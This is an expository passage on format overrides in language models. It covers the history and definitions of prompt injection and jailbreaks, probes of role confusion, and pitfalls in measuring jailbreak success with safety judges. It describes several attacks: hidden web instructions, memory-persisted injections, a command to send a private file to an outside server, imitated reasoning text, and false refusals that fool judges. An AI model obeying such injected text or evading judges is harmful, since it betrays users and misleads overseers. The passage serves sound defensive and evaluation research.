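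where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z is greater than 1, so enforcement cannot make the correct answer less probable. The proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer. If the right response is to decline and the grammar has no way to express that, its probability is zero, however good the model is.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the loss comes from enforcement rather than the request. Differences in the software that runs the model may explain part of the disagreement. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which running the same model on five different programs changed its accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 16.6 points and the success rate of jailbreaks by 8.9 points. A result about enforcement may therefore hold only for the software used to test it.

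Researchers agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason before the format applies. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had the open models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second step. This two-step method was significantly more accurate than answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two. Letting the model reason first within a single reply helped about as often but reduced accuracy in 11 comparisons. Their paper also cites a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason, can solve only a limited class of problems. The two-step method should also help with refusals, since the model can decline in its own words in the first step, as long as the second step can record the refusal.

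Developers still need strict formats because other programs read the output. A booking system cannot use a date inside a sentence, and a missing bracket can stop it from reading the record. When Lee and colleagues tested open models, only 55.7 percent of answers had the right format when the prompt asked for it, compared with 92.2 percent when the format was enforced. Anthropic says enforcement avoids problems such as malformed records, missing fields and repeated requests. Small models tend to need enforcement most, but models of that size were also the ones that lost correct uses of "None" in the tool-choice test.

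## How format overrides relate to prompt injection

A format override, an instruction to change the model's output format, is also a prompt injection if an attacker uses it to displace the instructions of the application or its user. A booking system that needs a date in a fixed field, for example, depends on the model keeping to that format even when the text it is processing contains an instruction to use another. The attacker may want only the new format, as when someone makes a company's chatbot talk like a pirate, or may use it for another purpose, such as preventing a refusal.

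### From a translation trick to hidden web text

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted several experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that developers were already building into products. Goodside told the model to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and give a mocking phrase as the translation, and GPT-3 wrote the phrase. It did the same after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. The instruction still called the result a translation, but it replaced the task by dictating the exact words.

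A day later, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took the name from SQL injection, in which someone types database code into a field meant for something like a person's name, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped that language models could one day accept instructions and data separately too, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection".

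One of the first defences was a format rule. Goodside asked GPT-3 to put the English text and the French translation in quotation marks on two labelled lines, and the model went back to translating. Brian Mastenbrook then got past this defence with text that imitated the labelled lines.

The same month, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. People soon got the bot to reveal its instructions, which were to be positive about remote work and to write in the "we" form. Someone also got it to threaten the president. The threat still used "we" and favoured remote work, so the attacker had replaced the bot's task but not its style rules. A format override replaces the style instead, and can leave the task unchanged.

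In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro studied prompt injection systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They built a tool that assembles hostile prompts from parts, tested it on GPT-3, and distinguished two aims, goal hijacking and prompt leaking. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines goal hijacking as making the model print a target phrase instead of performing its intended task, and prompt leaking as making it print some or all of its system prompt. Perez and Ribeiro concluded that either attack takes little skill.

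In all these cases, the attacker wrote to the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could instead leave instructions where a model would later read them, such as on a web page or in an email. The paper called this indirect prompt injection. The victim is then usually an ordinary user, who may never see the hostile text. In one test, Microsoft's Bing Chat followed instructions hidden in a web page's invisible comments when a user had the page open. Attacks on GitHub's coding assistant through code libraries worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs.

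Greshake and colleagues also used a format override as a stand-in for a worse instruction. They built a test application with a long-term memory and injected text that made the model store part of the attack there. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read its last conversation. It then began to talk like a pirate. Pirate speech is harmless and easy to notice, which makes it a convenient sign that an attacker has control.

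Injected instructions now appear on the ordinary web, though rarely. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. They also cite Google, which measured a 32 percent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Where a jailbreak ends and an injection begins

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by what it attacks (the model's safety training) and an injection by how it works (overriding the instructions of an application or user). An attack can therefore be a jailbreak, an injection, both or neither.

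They describe everything the model reads as a context with three parts:

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

A language model should follow the system prompt and the user's message, and treat data such as documents, web pages and tool results only as information. An attacker can put text in the user's message (direct injection) or in the data (indirect injection). The attack succeeds if the response achieves the attacker's objective and also violates the system prompt's rules or the original intent of the user's message. If neither the system prompt nor the user's message contains an instruction to override, the text is not an injection, however hostile.

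Making a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't cover recommending competitors. A user who gets dangerous instructions from a model by asking it to play their grandmother has jailbroken it, but this isn't an injection if the model has no system prompt.

In a March 2024 post collected in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if software joined trusted text from a developer to untrusted text from somebody else. His test depends on how the developer built the application, whereas Damianakis and Psounis also ask whether the untrusted text overrode anything. The two tests agree on most attacks, but a harmless document given to a summariser meets Willison's condition even though it isn't an attack.

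In a report on attacks against machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treated jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection. Willison (2026) calls this a misclassification. The distinction matters in practice because, he warns, a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a dangerous recipe but let through an email telling an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Such a detector would be even less likely to catch a demand for a table instead of a paragraph, because nothing in the demand is harmful.

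### Four cases

Format overrides test the boundary well because the same rule about wording can fall on either side of it. The table applies Damianakis and Psounis's definitions to four invented cases.

| Case | Overrides a trusted instruction? | Attacks safety training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user changes a chatbot's tone | Only if the application fixed the tone | No | Usually neither |
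| A document changes a summariser's output format | Yes | No | Injection |
| A user adds a format rule to avoid a refusal | Only if the application also bans the content | Yes | Jailbreak |
| A web page changes the task and prevents a refusal | Yes | Yes | Both |

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot to answer like a pirate. If the bank never specified a tone, the customer has only changed a default, which OpenAI's Model Spec allows. If the bank told the model to stay formal whatever customers ask, the customer is trying to override a rule they have no authority to change. When this works, the customer has used the same method as a direct prompt injection, though calling them an attacker seems excessive. Willison gives a similar example, in which someone tricks a translation app into talking like a pirate, and considers it harmless as long as the app has no confidential data and cannot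 take actions.

Suppose an energy company uses a model to summarise letters from customers. The company instructs it to return a JSON record with a summary and an urgency score from 1 to 5, which a program uses to sort the letters. In one letter, a customer asks for all replies in rhyming couplets. If the model obeys completely, the program receives a poem instead of a record and either stops or skips the letter. If the model obeys only partly, it may return a record that gives the urgency as "pressing, I confess" instead of a number, and the error may appear only later, when the program tries to sort the letters. In both cases, a third party's text has overridden the company's instruction. Safety training is irrelevant here because the model has written nothing harmful.

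The damage can spread to other people's letters. If one letter in 100 contains such a line and the software sends letters to the model in batches of 20, the share of batches with at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

One percent of the letters could cause nearly a fifth of the batches to fail. Processing each letter separately would limit the damage to the letter that caused it.

Greshake and colleagues classify disruptions of this kind as attacks on availability. An attacker might make the model useless, block one of its functions or corrupt the data it exchanges with other programs. They consider corruption more dangerous because it is harder to notice. In the letters example, constrained decoding would prevent the poem, and a schema that requires a number would prevent the verbal score. Neither would stop an instruction to mark the letter as a 1 when it should be a 5, because the resulting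 record would still be valid. Such an instruction is an injection without a format override.

The disruption can be accidental. In June 2024, Willison described a chatbot that searched his software documentation for passages relevant to each question. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil. The documentation included an example of a user telling a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the search returned that passage because it always returns the closest match, however distant. Willison calls this an accidental prompt injection. The instruction assigned a persona instead of a format, but a style guide or a school worksheet could change a program's output format in the same way. He found a similar problem with an OpenAI model that reads scripts aloud. When a script contained a stage direction to whisper the next part, the model sometimes whispered and sometimes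 said "Whisper" out loud.

If a user sends a harmful request to a model with no system prompt and bans the usual words of a refusal to keep it from refusing, the message is a jailbreak. It doesn't override any instruction from a developer or another user. But many consumer products do have a system prompt, and developers sometimes put safety rules in it. Willison gives the example of ChatGPT's image generator, which had a long list of such restrictions. In a product like that, the same message may override a developer's rule as well as the model's training. Whether a text is an injection can therefore depend on the application that receives it.

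Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page tells the assistant to produce forbidden material instead, in a layout with no room for a refusal. The text overrides the user's request and also attacks the model's safety training. Combining the two can help an attacker. In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed the same kind of prompt when it came from a web page. The filter checked what the user typed but not what the model retrieved. Microsoft has had more than three years to change this, so the result describes Bing Chat only as it was then, but the risk remains in any system whose filter has the same gap.

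In all four cases, the format override can be an injection, which works only because the model gives the text more authority than its source deserves. The chat template labels every source, so the model has the information it needs to tell a user's instruction from a web page's, but it doesn't always use that information.

### How role probes work

A model might follow instructions in a web page for either of two reasons. It may identify the text as coming from the page and obey anyway, or it may treat the text as if it came from the user. The model's replies look the same either way. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to distinguish the two cases by measuring the model's internal activity.

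They use a *role probe*, a simple classifier that estimates which role the model assigns to a token from the model's activity at that token. Suitable training data is hard to find. In real conversations, text with the user label reads like questions and requests, while text with the reasoning label reads like notes, so a classifier trained on these conversations might learn to recognise requests and notes without learning anything about the labels.

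Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same text under every label:

1. They took about 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model, with no conversations in them.
2. They made five copies of each passage and labelled them as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text.
3. They ran the copies through the model and recorded its internal activity at each token of the passage, leaving out the tokens of the labels.
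4. They trained the probe to tell from this activity which label surrounded the passage.

Since the words were identical, the probe could learn only how the labels affected the model's activity. The researchers also added random filler where needed so that the probe could not rely on a token's position.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression, which turns the activity h at a token into a probability for each role r:

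P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

The probe learns the weights wᵣ and the constant bᵣ for each role, and the sum covers all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", a common name for a model's reasoning.

### Why style outweighs the label

To see whether the probes worked on real text, the researchers tested them on three versions of a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. In the version with the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85 percent CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3 percent and the final answers 5 percent. So the probe recognised reasoning even though its training text contained none.

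With all the labels removed, the reasoning still averaged 83 percent CoTness. The probe was trained to detect the effect of a label, so the style of the text must produce much the same internal activity as the label does. Giving the reasoning the wrong label made almost no difference. When the researchers put the entire conversation under the user label, the reasoning averaged 85 percent CoTness and only 2 percent Userness.

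They repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four open models. The table shows the average Userness of human-written messages, first labeled correctly and then labeled as tool output. If Userness depended only on the label, the last column would be close to zero.

| Model | Userness with user label | Userness with tool label |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
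| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

The wrong label lowered Userness by between 3 and 12 percentage points, but style had a far larger effect. Ye and colleagues call this *role confusion*, meaning that the model treats text as coming from the source it sounds like, even when the label names a different source.

Besides style, an explicit claim such as "this text is from the user" also raised Userness, although a web page can contain that sentence too. For system messages, position mattered most. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the sequence registered almost entirely as system text, while a real system message placed 100 tokens later registered as only about 5 percent system text. The researchers tested this on only one model and note that companies train models to handle system prompts in very different ways.

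### Does confusion lead to successful attacks?

A misleading signal inside the model matters for security only if it affects what the model does. Ye and colleagues tested this by inserting text written to resemble the target model's own reasoning. Across six OpenAI models, the attack succeeded about 60 percent of the time, compared with nearly zero for the same harmful requests without the inserted text.

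The more informative experiment removed the imitated style by having a second model rewrite each inserted passage in ordinary language while keeping its argument. The attack's average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. In gpt-oss-20b, the average CoTness of the inserted text fell from 79 to 29 percent, and the model now mostly represented the text as the user's. Persuasion cannot easily explain the difference, because the argument was the same. Absurd arguments also worked about as well as plausible ones, with success rates of 60 and 63 percent, which suggests that the attack's success did not depend on the merits of the argument.

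Grammar affected the success rate more than vocabulary did. Models often reason in clipped fragments, and turning only those fragments into standard sentences lowered success on gpt-oss-20b from 61 to 26 percent. Replacing the most typical phrases lowered it to 42 percent, and changing the pronouns lowered it only to 58 percent. The grammatical form of a text can therefore affect how much authority a model gives it, as well as whether the model refuses a request in that form.

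The researchers then studied ordinary injections by asking gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was the same in all 1,000 tests, but the text around it came from 212 different templates. Some attributed the command to the user or a tool, some imitated the markup of other models, and 30 indicated no source. The probe measured the Userness of the command alone. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group of tests with the lowest Userness, and the rate rose almost steadily across the groups to 70 percent in the highest.

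Templates that claim to come from the user might simply be better attacks for some other reason. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts success from both Userness and the claimed source:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if it claims to be the user) − 0.64 (if it claims to be a tool)

When two templates claim the same source, one with Userness ten percentage points higher has about 1.8 times the odds of success (e^0.601). The probe therefore measures something beyond the claimed source, and it does so before the model begins its reply.

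This is good evidence that role confusion predicts success, but weaker evidence that it causes success. The researchers changed the text and saw both Userness and success change, but they did not change the role signal inside the model while keeping the text fixed. A template might therefore raise Userness and success separately. The 1,000 tests also used one model and one command, and the probes cover four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

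Role confusion also does not always make a model obey injected commands. In an earlier test with similar hidden commands, ordinary injections succeeded 26 percent of the time on gpt-oss-20b but at most 2 percent of the time on the other models. If larger models confuse roles as readily as the result for gpt-oss-120b suggests, something else must have stopped those attacks. Ye and colleagues think the models had learned to recognise common attacks and would remain vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. In June 2026, Willison took the study as confirmation that models cannot reliably separate trusted from untrusted text. That is a fair reading of the probe results, but the low success rates show that a model that confuses roles can still refuse many injected commands.

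A more recent finding supports the idea that models give special weight to their own reasoning. Some companies send users encrypted blocks of a model's reasoning, and Willison reported in August 2026 that researchers had passed such blocks from one model to another. Models were much more likely to follow instructions that arrived this way. These instructions really were in the place reserved for reasoning, so the models had not mistaken other text for reasoning. Because models give so much weight to text in that place, text that merely sounds like reasoning can also be dangerous. The companies have since blocked the method.

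### Format overrides that imitate no source

Most format overrides do not impersonate anyone. When a student asks for an answer in verse, the instruction comes from the user, is labeled as user text and sounds like a user. The model obeys it without any confusion about its source. The same is true when a user adds a format rule to a harmful request. Ye and colleagues limit their claim about jailbreaks to those that impersonate a more trusted role, and leave open whether other kinds of attack also depend on role confusion.

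Some earlier results suggest that many format overrides do not work by misleading the model about where an instruction comes from. The inverted rules that Wei and colleagues tested presumably sounded as if they came from the same source as the originals, yet they did not work at all. The letter-only rule of Epifantsev and colleagues worked equally well in the system message and the user message. Since both are legitimate sources, the rule is unlikely to have worked because the model mistook its source. The competing objectives account explains both results more simply.

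Role confusion is a more plausible explanation when the format override is in a document. A line such as "Reply in rhyming couplets" includes no claim about who wrote it, but it is a command, and commands are far more common in user messages than in documents. Most of the tuning prompts that Klerings and colleagues examined ended with an imperative, so a model could have learned to associate that form with the user. It might then treat a command in a letter as the user's, even if the writer made no attempt to imitate a user.

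The evidence is mixed on whether imperative phrasing makes a model treat a command as the user's. In the 1,000 agent tests, templates that gave no indication of a source tended to produce low Userness, even though the command inside them was still an imperative. In a separate set of 100 web pages, injected commands averaged 51 percent Userness and 33 percent for the correct role, tool, but the researchers had written those commands in the style of a user. Imperative phrasing may make this mistake more likely without being enough to cause it.

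Response priming is another possible link, because the dictated opening is usually written in the style of an assistant. Ye and colleagues found that text in this style kept 85 to 98 percent of the assistant role even under a tool label. The model might therefore treat the dictated opening partly as something it has already written, which would make a refusal less natural. But their test used whole replies, and a few quoted words inside a user's instruction may not have the same effect.

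Researchers could test the idea for documents fairly simply by placing a harmless override, such as a request for a rhyming summary, in many documents and varying its wording without ever naming a source. One version might be a command and another a plain statement that summaries in this archive usually rhyme. If role confusion matters, the model should follow the override more often when the probe assigns it to the user, even among overrides with the same grammar. If the model follows it just as often when the probe correctly assigns it to the document, it is doing so for another reason.

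That experiment would still show only a correlation. A stronger one would leave the words unchanged but weaken the user signal inside the model as the model reads the line, much as Klerings and colleagues did with the feature for imperatives. The summary should then stop rhyming. The researchers would also need to check that the model still rhymed when the user really asked for it, because they might have damaged its ability to follow instructions or write verse.

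A test of refusals would need the format rule to come from a real user. Researchers could send the same harmful requests with and without the rule and use the probes to compare how the model assigns roles. Role confusion could explain a fall in refusals only if those assignments changed, for example if the model began to treat a dictated opening as the assistant's own words. If refusals fell while the assignments stayed the same, the cause would more likely be competing objectives or the associations that models learn between a style and harmless requests.

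## What a reported success rate shows

Researchers measuring whether a format override weakens refusals must decide which replies are refusals, and the override makes that harder. People and software often recognise a refusal by its opening words or apologetic tone, and a format override can remove both without making the reply harmful.

The simplest scoring method is the most likely to misjudge replies to these prompts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early studies often counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry". If a prompt bans apologies and the model writes "Request declined", this method counts the refusal as a success. Other studies used classifiers that detect toxic language, which can flag replies that don't answer the request and miss harmful answers written in neutral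 language.

### Four outcomes

Suppose researchers send a model 100 harmful requests and require every answer to be in verse, with no apology. The table gives invented counts for the four possible kinds of reply and shows which kinds each of three scoring methods would count as successes.

| Reply | Count | No usual refusal phrase | Not a refusal | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in unusual form, such as a couplet that declines | 30 | Yes | No | No |
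| Harmless compliance, such as a poem on the subject with nothing usable in it | 35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Garbled or useless output | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful compliance | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reported rate | | 100% | 70% | 20% |

Only the last column shows an attack success rate as defined here. Wei and colleagues counted every on-topic reply, so their method would give 55 percent.

Some replies belong to two rows. One of OpenAI's "safe completions", for example, is partly a refusal and partly harmless compliance. A reply can also open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. A method that records only whether the model refused can't score either kind well.

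### When only the wrapping changes

Most researchers now use a safety judge that reads the whole reply. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges respond to what a reply contains or to how it sounds. They took 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. They added a fixed piece of text, which they call a wrapper, before or after each reply. Six wrappers made harmful replies sound safer, for instance by adding ethical reflection, and three made refusals sound more dangerous. Because the reply itself stayed the same, any change in a judge's verdict was an error.

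For harmful replies, they measured

flip rate = P(judged safe with the wrapper | harmful, and judged unsafe without it)

A judge can also give different verdicts on identical text, so they measured how often that happened. The table shows the results for the two wrappers with the largest effects. One put a false refusal before the harmful reply, and the other said the material was for a university course.

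| Judge | False refusal | University course | Disagrees with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

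The false refusal barely affected most judges, but two had serious and different weaknesses. It changed 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct verdicts (19.9 percent), and taking the majority of three verdicts lowered that rate only to 18.2 percent. The rate fell to 1.7 percent when shorter instructions told the same model to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content. The general instructions had already warned that a reply which refuses and then supplies the details is unsafe.

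A false refusal adds a claim as well as changing the tone, so it is arguably more than style. Wrappers that added only commentary had smaller effects, changing 2.1 percent of correct verdicts on GPT-4o-mini and 1.7 percent on Llama Guard 4.

Both kinds of error matter for format overrides. One form of response priming in PIAtlas requires the model to refuse first and then comply, so a judge misled by the refusal would report too little harm. Another form requires an eager opening, but the model may still refuse afterward. When Zhou and colleagues put a sentence promising the requested information before refusals, a judge that only matched phrases changed all 287 of its correct verdicts to "unsafe". This result is puzzling because adding a false refusal to harmful replies never changed the same judge's verdict, even though the false refusal contained a phrase from the judge's list.

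Human annotators checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled the reply as a refusal even though it contained usable harmful content, often as part of a role-play. The first annotator was an author of the study, and the second saw only 40 of the 145 items in the full check.

The replies came from GPT-4 and three other old models, and most of the judges were small or mid-sized. More importantly, the study cannot show how accurately a judge reads verse or telegraphic prose, because a wrapper leaves the reply itself unchanged and a format override changes all of it. The form of the reply may matter, since the false refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 46 percent of replies containing disinformation but on none of the 17 about malware. This may be because a framing sentence blends into prose better than into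 code.

If a judge's accuracy does depend on format, it can create an effect that does not exist. Let h be the true share of harmful replies, r the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = h × r + (1 − h) × f

Suppose 2 percent of a model's replies are harmful, whether they are in prose or verse, and the judge flags all of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless prose replies and 10 percent of harmless verse replies, the measured rate of harm is 4.0 percent for prose and 11.8 percent for verse. Telling the model to write in verse would appear to nearly triple the rate of harmful replies, even though the true rate is unchanged.

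Using the same judge throughout does not remove this error. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that tests models with and without jailbreaks and reports the difference. Both tests use the same judge, but a change in the format of the replies could still explain the difference.

### Two judges and the same replies

Judges can disagree widely about the same replies. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) had two judges label replies from a small Qwen model. The attack success rate, the share of replies flagged as unsafe, was 4.4 percent with Granite Guardian and 0.3 percent with the judge from the HarmBench benchmark.

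In a blind check of 500 replies, people agreed with 79 percent of HarmBench's flags but only 14 percent of Granite's. They also found harm in 3 percent of the checked replies that neither judge had flagged. Such unflagged replies made up about 95 percent of all replies, so if the sample was representative, nearly 3 percent of all replies were harmful but unflagged. HarmBench would then have missed most of the harm, and Granite's total may have been closer to the truth even though most of its flags were wrong. This estimate is rough, because the 95 percent interval for the 3 percent figure runs from 1 to 9 percent.

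### Comparing six evaluators

Mu compared six evaluators from recent jailbreak research on two sets of replies that people had labelled. They define success differently:

- JailbreakBench asks a model for a single overall verdict.
- HarmBench uses a classifier trained to recognise whether a reply is an instance of a particular harmful behaviour.
- JailbreakRadar requires relevant content that goes beyond repeating the prompt, and either some of the requested information or an expression of willingness to provide it.
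- StrongReject gives refusals a score of zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are.
- JADES splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each.
- JailMeter first extracts the relevant parts of the reply, then judges whether they answer the request completely enough.

JailbreakRadar's rule is a poor fit for response priming. If the prompt dictates an eager opening, that opening counts as an expression of willingness, so the rule could score an on-topic but harmless reply as a success.

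On the first set, 400 replies that included refusals, JADES agreed with people 92.3 percent of the time, StrongReject 89.5 percent and HarmBench 88.3 percent. JADES wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the failed attacks. Although that error rate is low for a judge, it is high for testing a well-defended model. If only 1 percent of replies were harmful, false flags would add nearly six percentage points to the reported success rate.

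The second set contained 330 replies, none of them an outright refusal, of which people had labelled 73 as successful attacks. JADES again did best, with 95.2 percent agreement. JailbreakBench reached 85.5 percent, but a judge that labelled every reply a failure would reach 77.9 percent. JailbreakBench's scores correspond to 55 successes found, 18 missed and 30 failures wrongly flagged. It would give a success rate of 25.8 percent, close to the true 22.1 percent, because its errors partly cancel out. A plausible success rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate, and the errors may not cancel out when the format changes.

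Mu ran the five evaluators that need a general language model on the same model, so the differences between them come mainly from their methods. But the first set of replies came from the team behind JADES and the second from the team behind JailMeter, so each set may favour its own team's definition of success. JADES led on the JailMeter team's data, which makes its result more convincing. Both sets are in English, and people also sometimes disagree about what counts as a success.

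### Repeated attempts

A rate also depends on how many attempts each request gets, as the ten-attempt results of Klerings and colleagues showed. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 5 percent, this is about 40 percent after ten attempts. Researchers often call such a figure a best-of-N rate.

The formula can't convert a per-attempt rate into a best-of-N rate, because requests differ. The table shows three invented models, each tested on 100 requests.

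| Chance of success on each attempt | Average rate per attempt | Best-of-ten rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 40% |
| 50% for 10 requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 10% |
| 100% for 5 requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% |

These models have the same per-attempt success rate, but the first would look eight times as vulnerable as the third in a best-of-ten test.

"Ten attempts" is also ambiguous. Biroli separates the number of altered versions of a request, N, from the number of replies sampled for each version, M. The success rate is then the average over all requests of

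1 − [average over versions of (1 − p)ᴹ]ᴺ

Suppose half of the possible versions of a prompt always work and the other half never do. Sampling ten replies to one randomly chosen version gives a 50 percent chance of at least one success, while sampling one reply to each of ten randomly chosen versions gives a 99.9 percent chance. A success rate from trying ten different format rules is therefore not comparable with one from trying the same rule ten times.

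False flags also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless replies, it has an 18 percent chance of flagging at least one of ten independent harmless replies, and an 87 percent chance of flagging at least one of a hundred. Biroli tested 10,000 versions of each of 400 requests on one small model. One of the two judges, Granite, flagged replies to every request at least 90 times. When a success required both judges to flag the same reply, 39 of the requests never succeeded.

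Public trackers also count attempts in different ways. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 1.4 percent chance that one attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in the same tracker's prompt injection test, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks. These two figures can't be used to judge which model is safer, because the tests differ in both the task and the number of attempts.

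In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. A cost is easier to relate to a real attacker than a percentage is, but it depends on how well the testers search.

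### Whether the answers are any good

A model that stops refusing does not necessarily give a useful answer. In the second set of replies that Mu used, GPT-4o mini never refused outright, yet people judged only 22 percent of the attacks successful. Zhou and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which many attacks with reported success rates near 100 percent produced incomplete harmful content. None of these results isolates the effect of format overrides, but they show that counting non-refusals can greatly overstate the number of harmful answers.

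Format rules can lower the quality of a model's answers for two reasons. The format itself may make the task harder, as Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found with harmless questions in JSON and other formats. The model may also give a vague answer because part of its safety training still has an effect. Researchers sometimes call the loss of quality under a jailbreak a "jailbreak tax".

Researchers can measure both effects without producing anything dangerous. They can train a model to refuse school arithmetic, apply the format override and check the answers it then gives. Comparing these answers with the original model's, with and without the same format, shows how much accuracy the model loses because of the format and how much it loses in getting past the refusal. Researchers can also use multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, which a program can score without a safety judge,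 but a model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Even an accurate success rate doesn't measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a common scale for measuring this. The scale covers attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, according to Kumari's *Explained*. It has four scores, from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes as follows.

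| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

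The first two scores measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. An attack success rate doesn't measure whether the answers a format rule produces are better than what other tools already offer. If they are no better, a well-known rule might score 3 for ease of discovery but 0 for capability gain.

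The baseline moves as models and tools improve, so a rating needs a date. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak rated zero, but through ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 of the framework until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then. Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own severity framework when it made Claude Fable 5 available again, and Tom's Hardware finds the two frameworks strikingly similar.

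### What a test of a format override should report

The basic test compares the same requests with and without the format rule. A third version should include a similar rule that still allows a refusal, like the inverted rules of Wei and colleagues, so that prompt length cannot explain the result. Researchers should also say whether the original requests already contain style phrases, because those phrases can raise the success rate by themselves.

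The test also needs harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of national security and public safety risks, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one and reports separate scores for harmful answers and needless refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures both. Adding a format override to harmless requests would show whether it removes refusals in general or makes the model more likely to treat requests as suspicious, as may have happened with Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

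A report of the results should then include:

- the number of replies in each of the four outcomes, with and without the rule
- the judge's name, version, instructions and threshold
- a human check of replies in the format being tested, including some that the judge passed
- the flip rate, which Zhou and colleagues recommend printing beside the main result
- the number of attempts per request, whether each used the same wording, and the rate for a single attempt
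- the model's version, its system prompt, the sampling settings and whether software enforced the format

A report should also show how much of the result could be due to chance. No successes in 32 requests, as with Claude v1.3 under response priming, is compatible with a true rate as high as about 9 percent. When researchers use the same requests in both conditions, the number of requests that changed outcome is what matters. Suppose harmful replies rise from 4 to 9 out of 200, and the 9 include the original 4. The rate has more than doubled, but only five requests changed outcome. If the rule had no effect, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16.

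## What defences do and where they fall short

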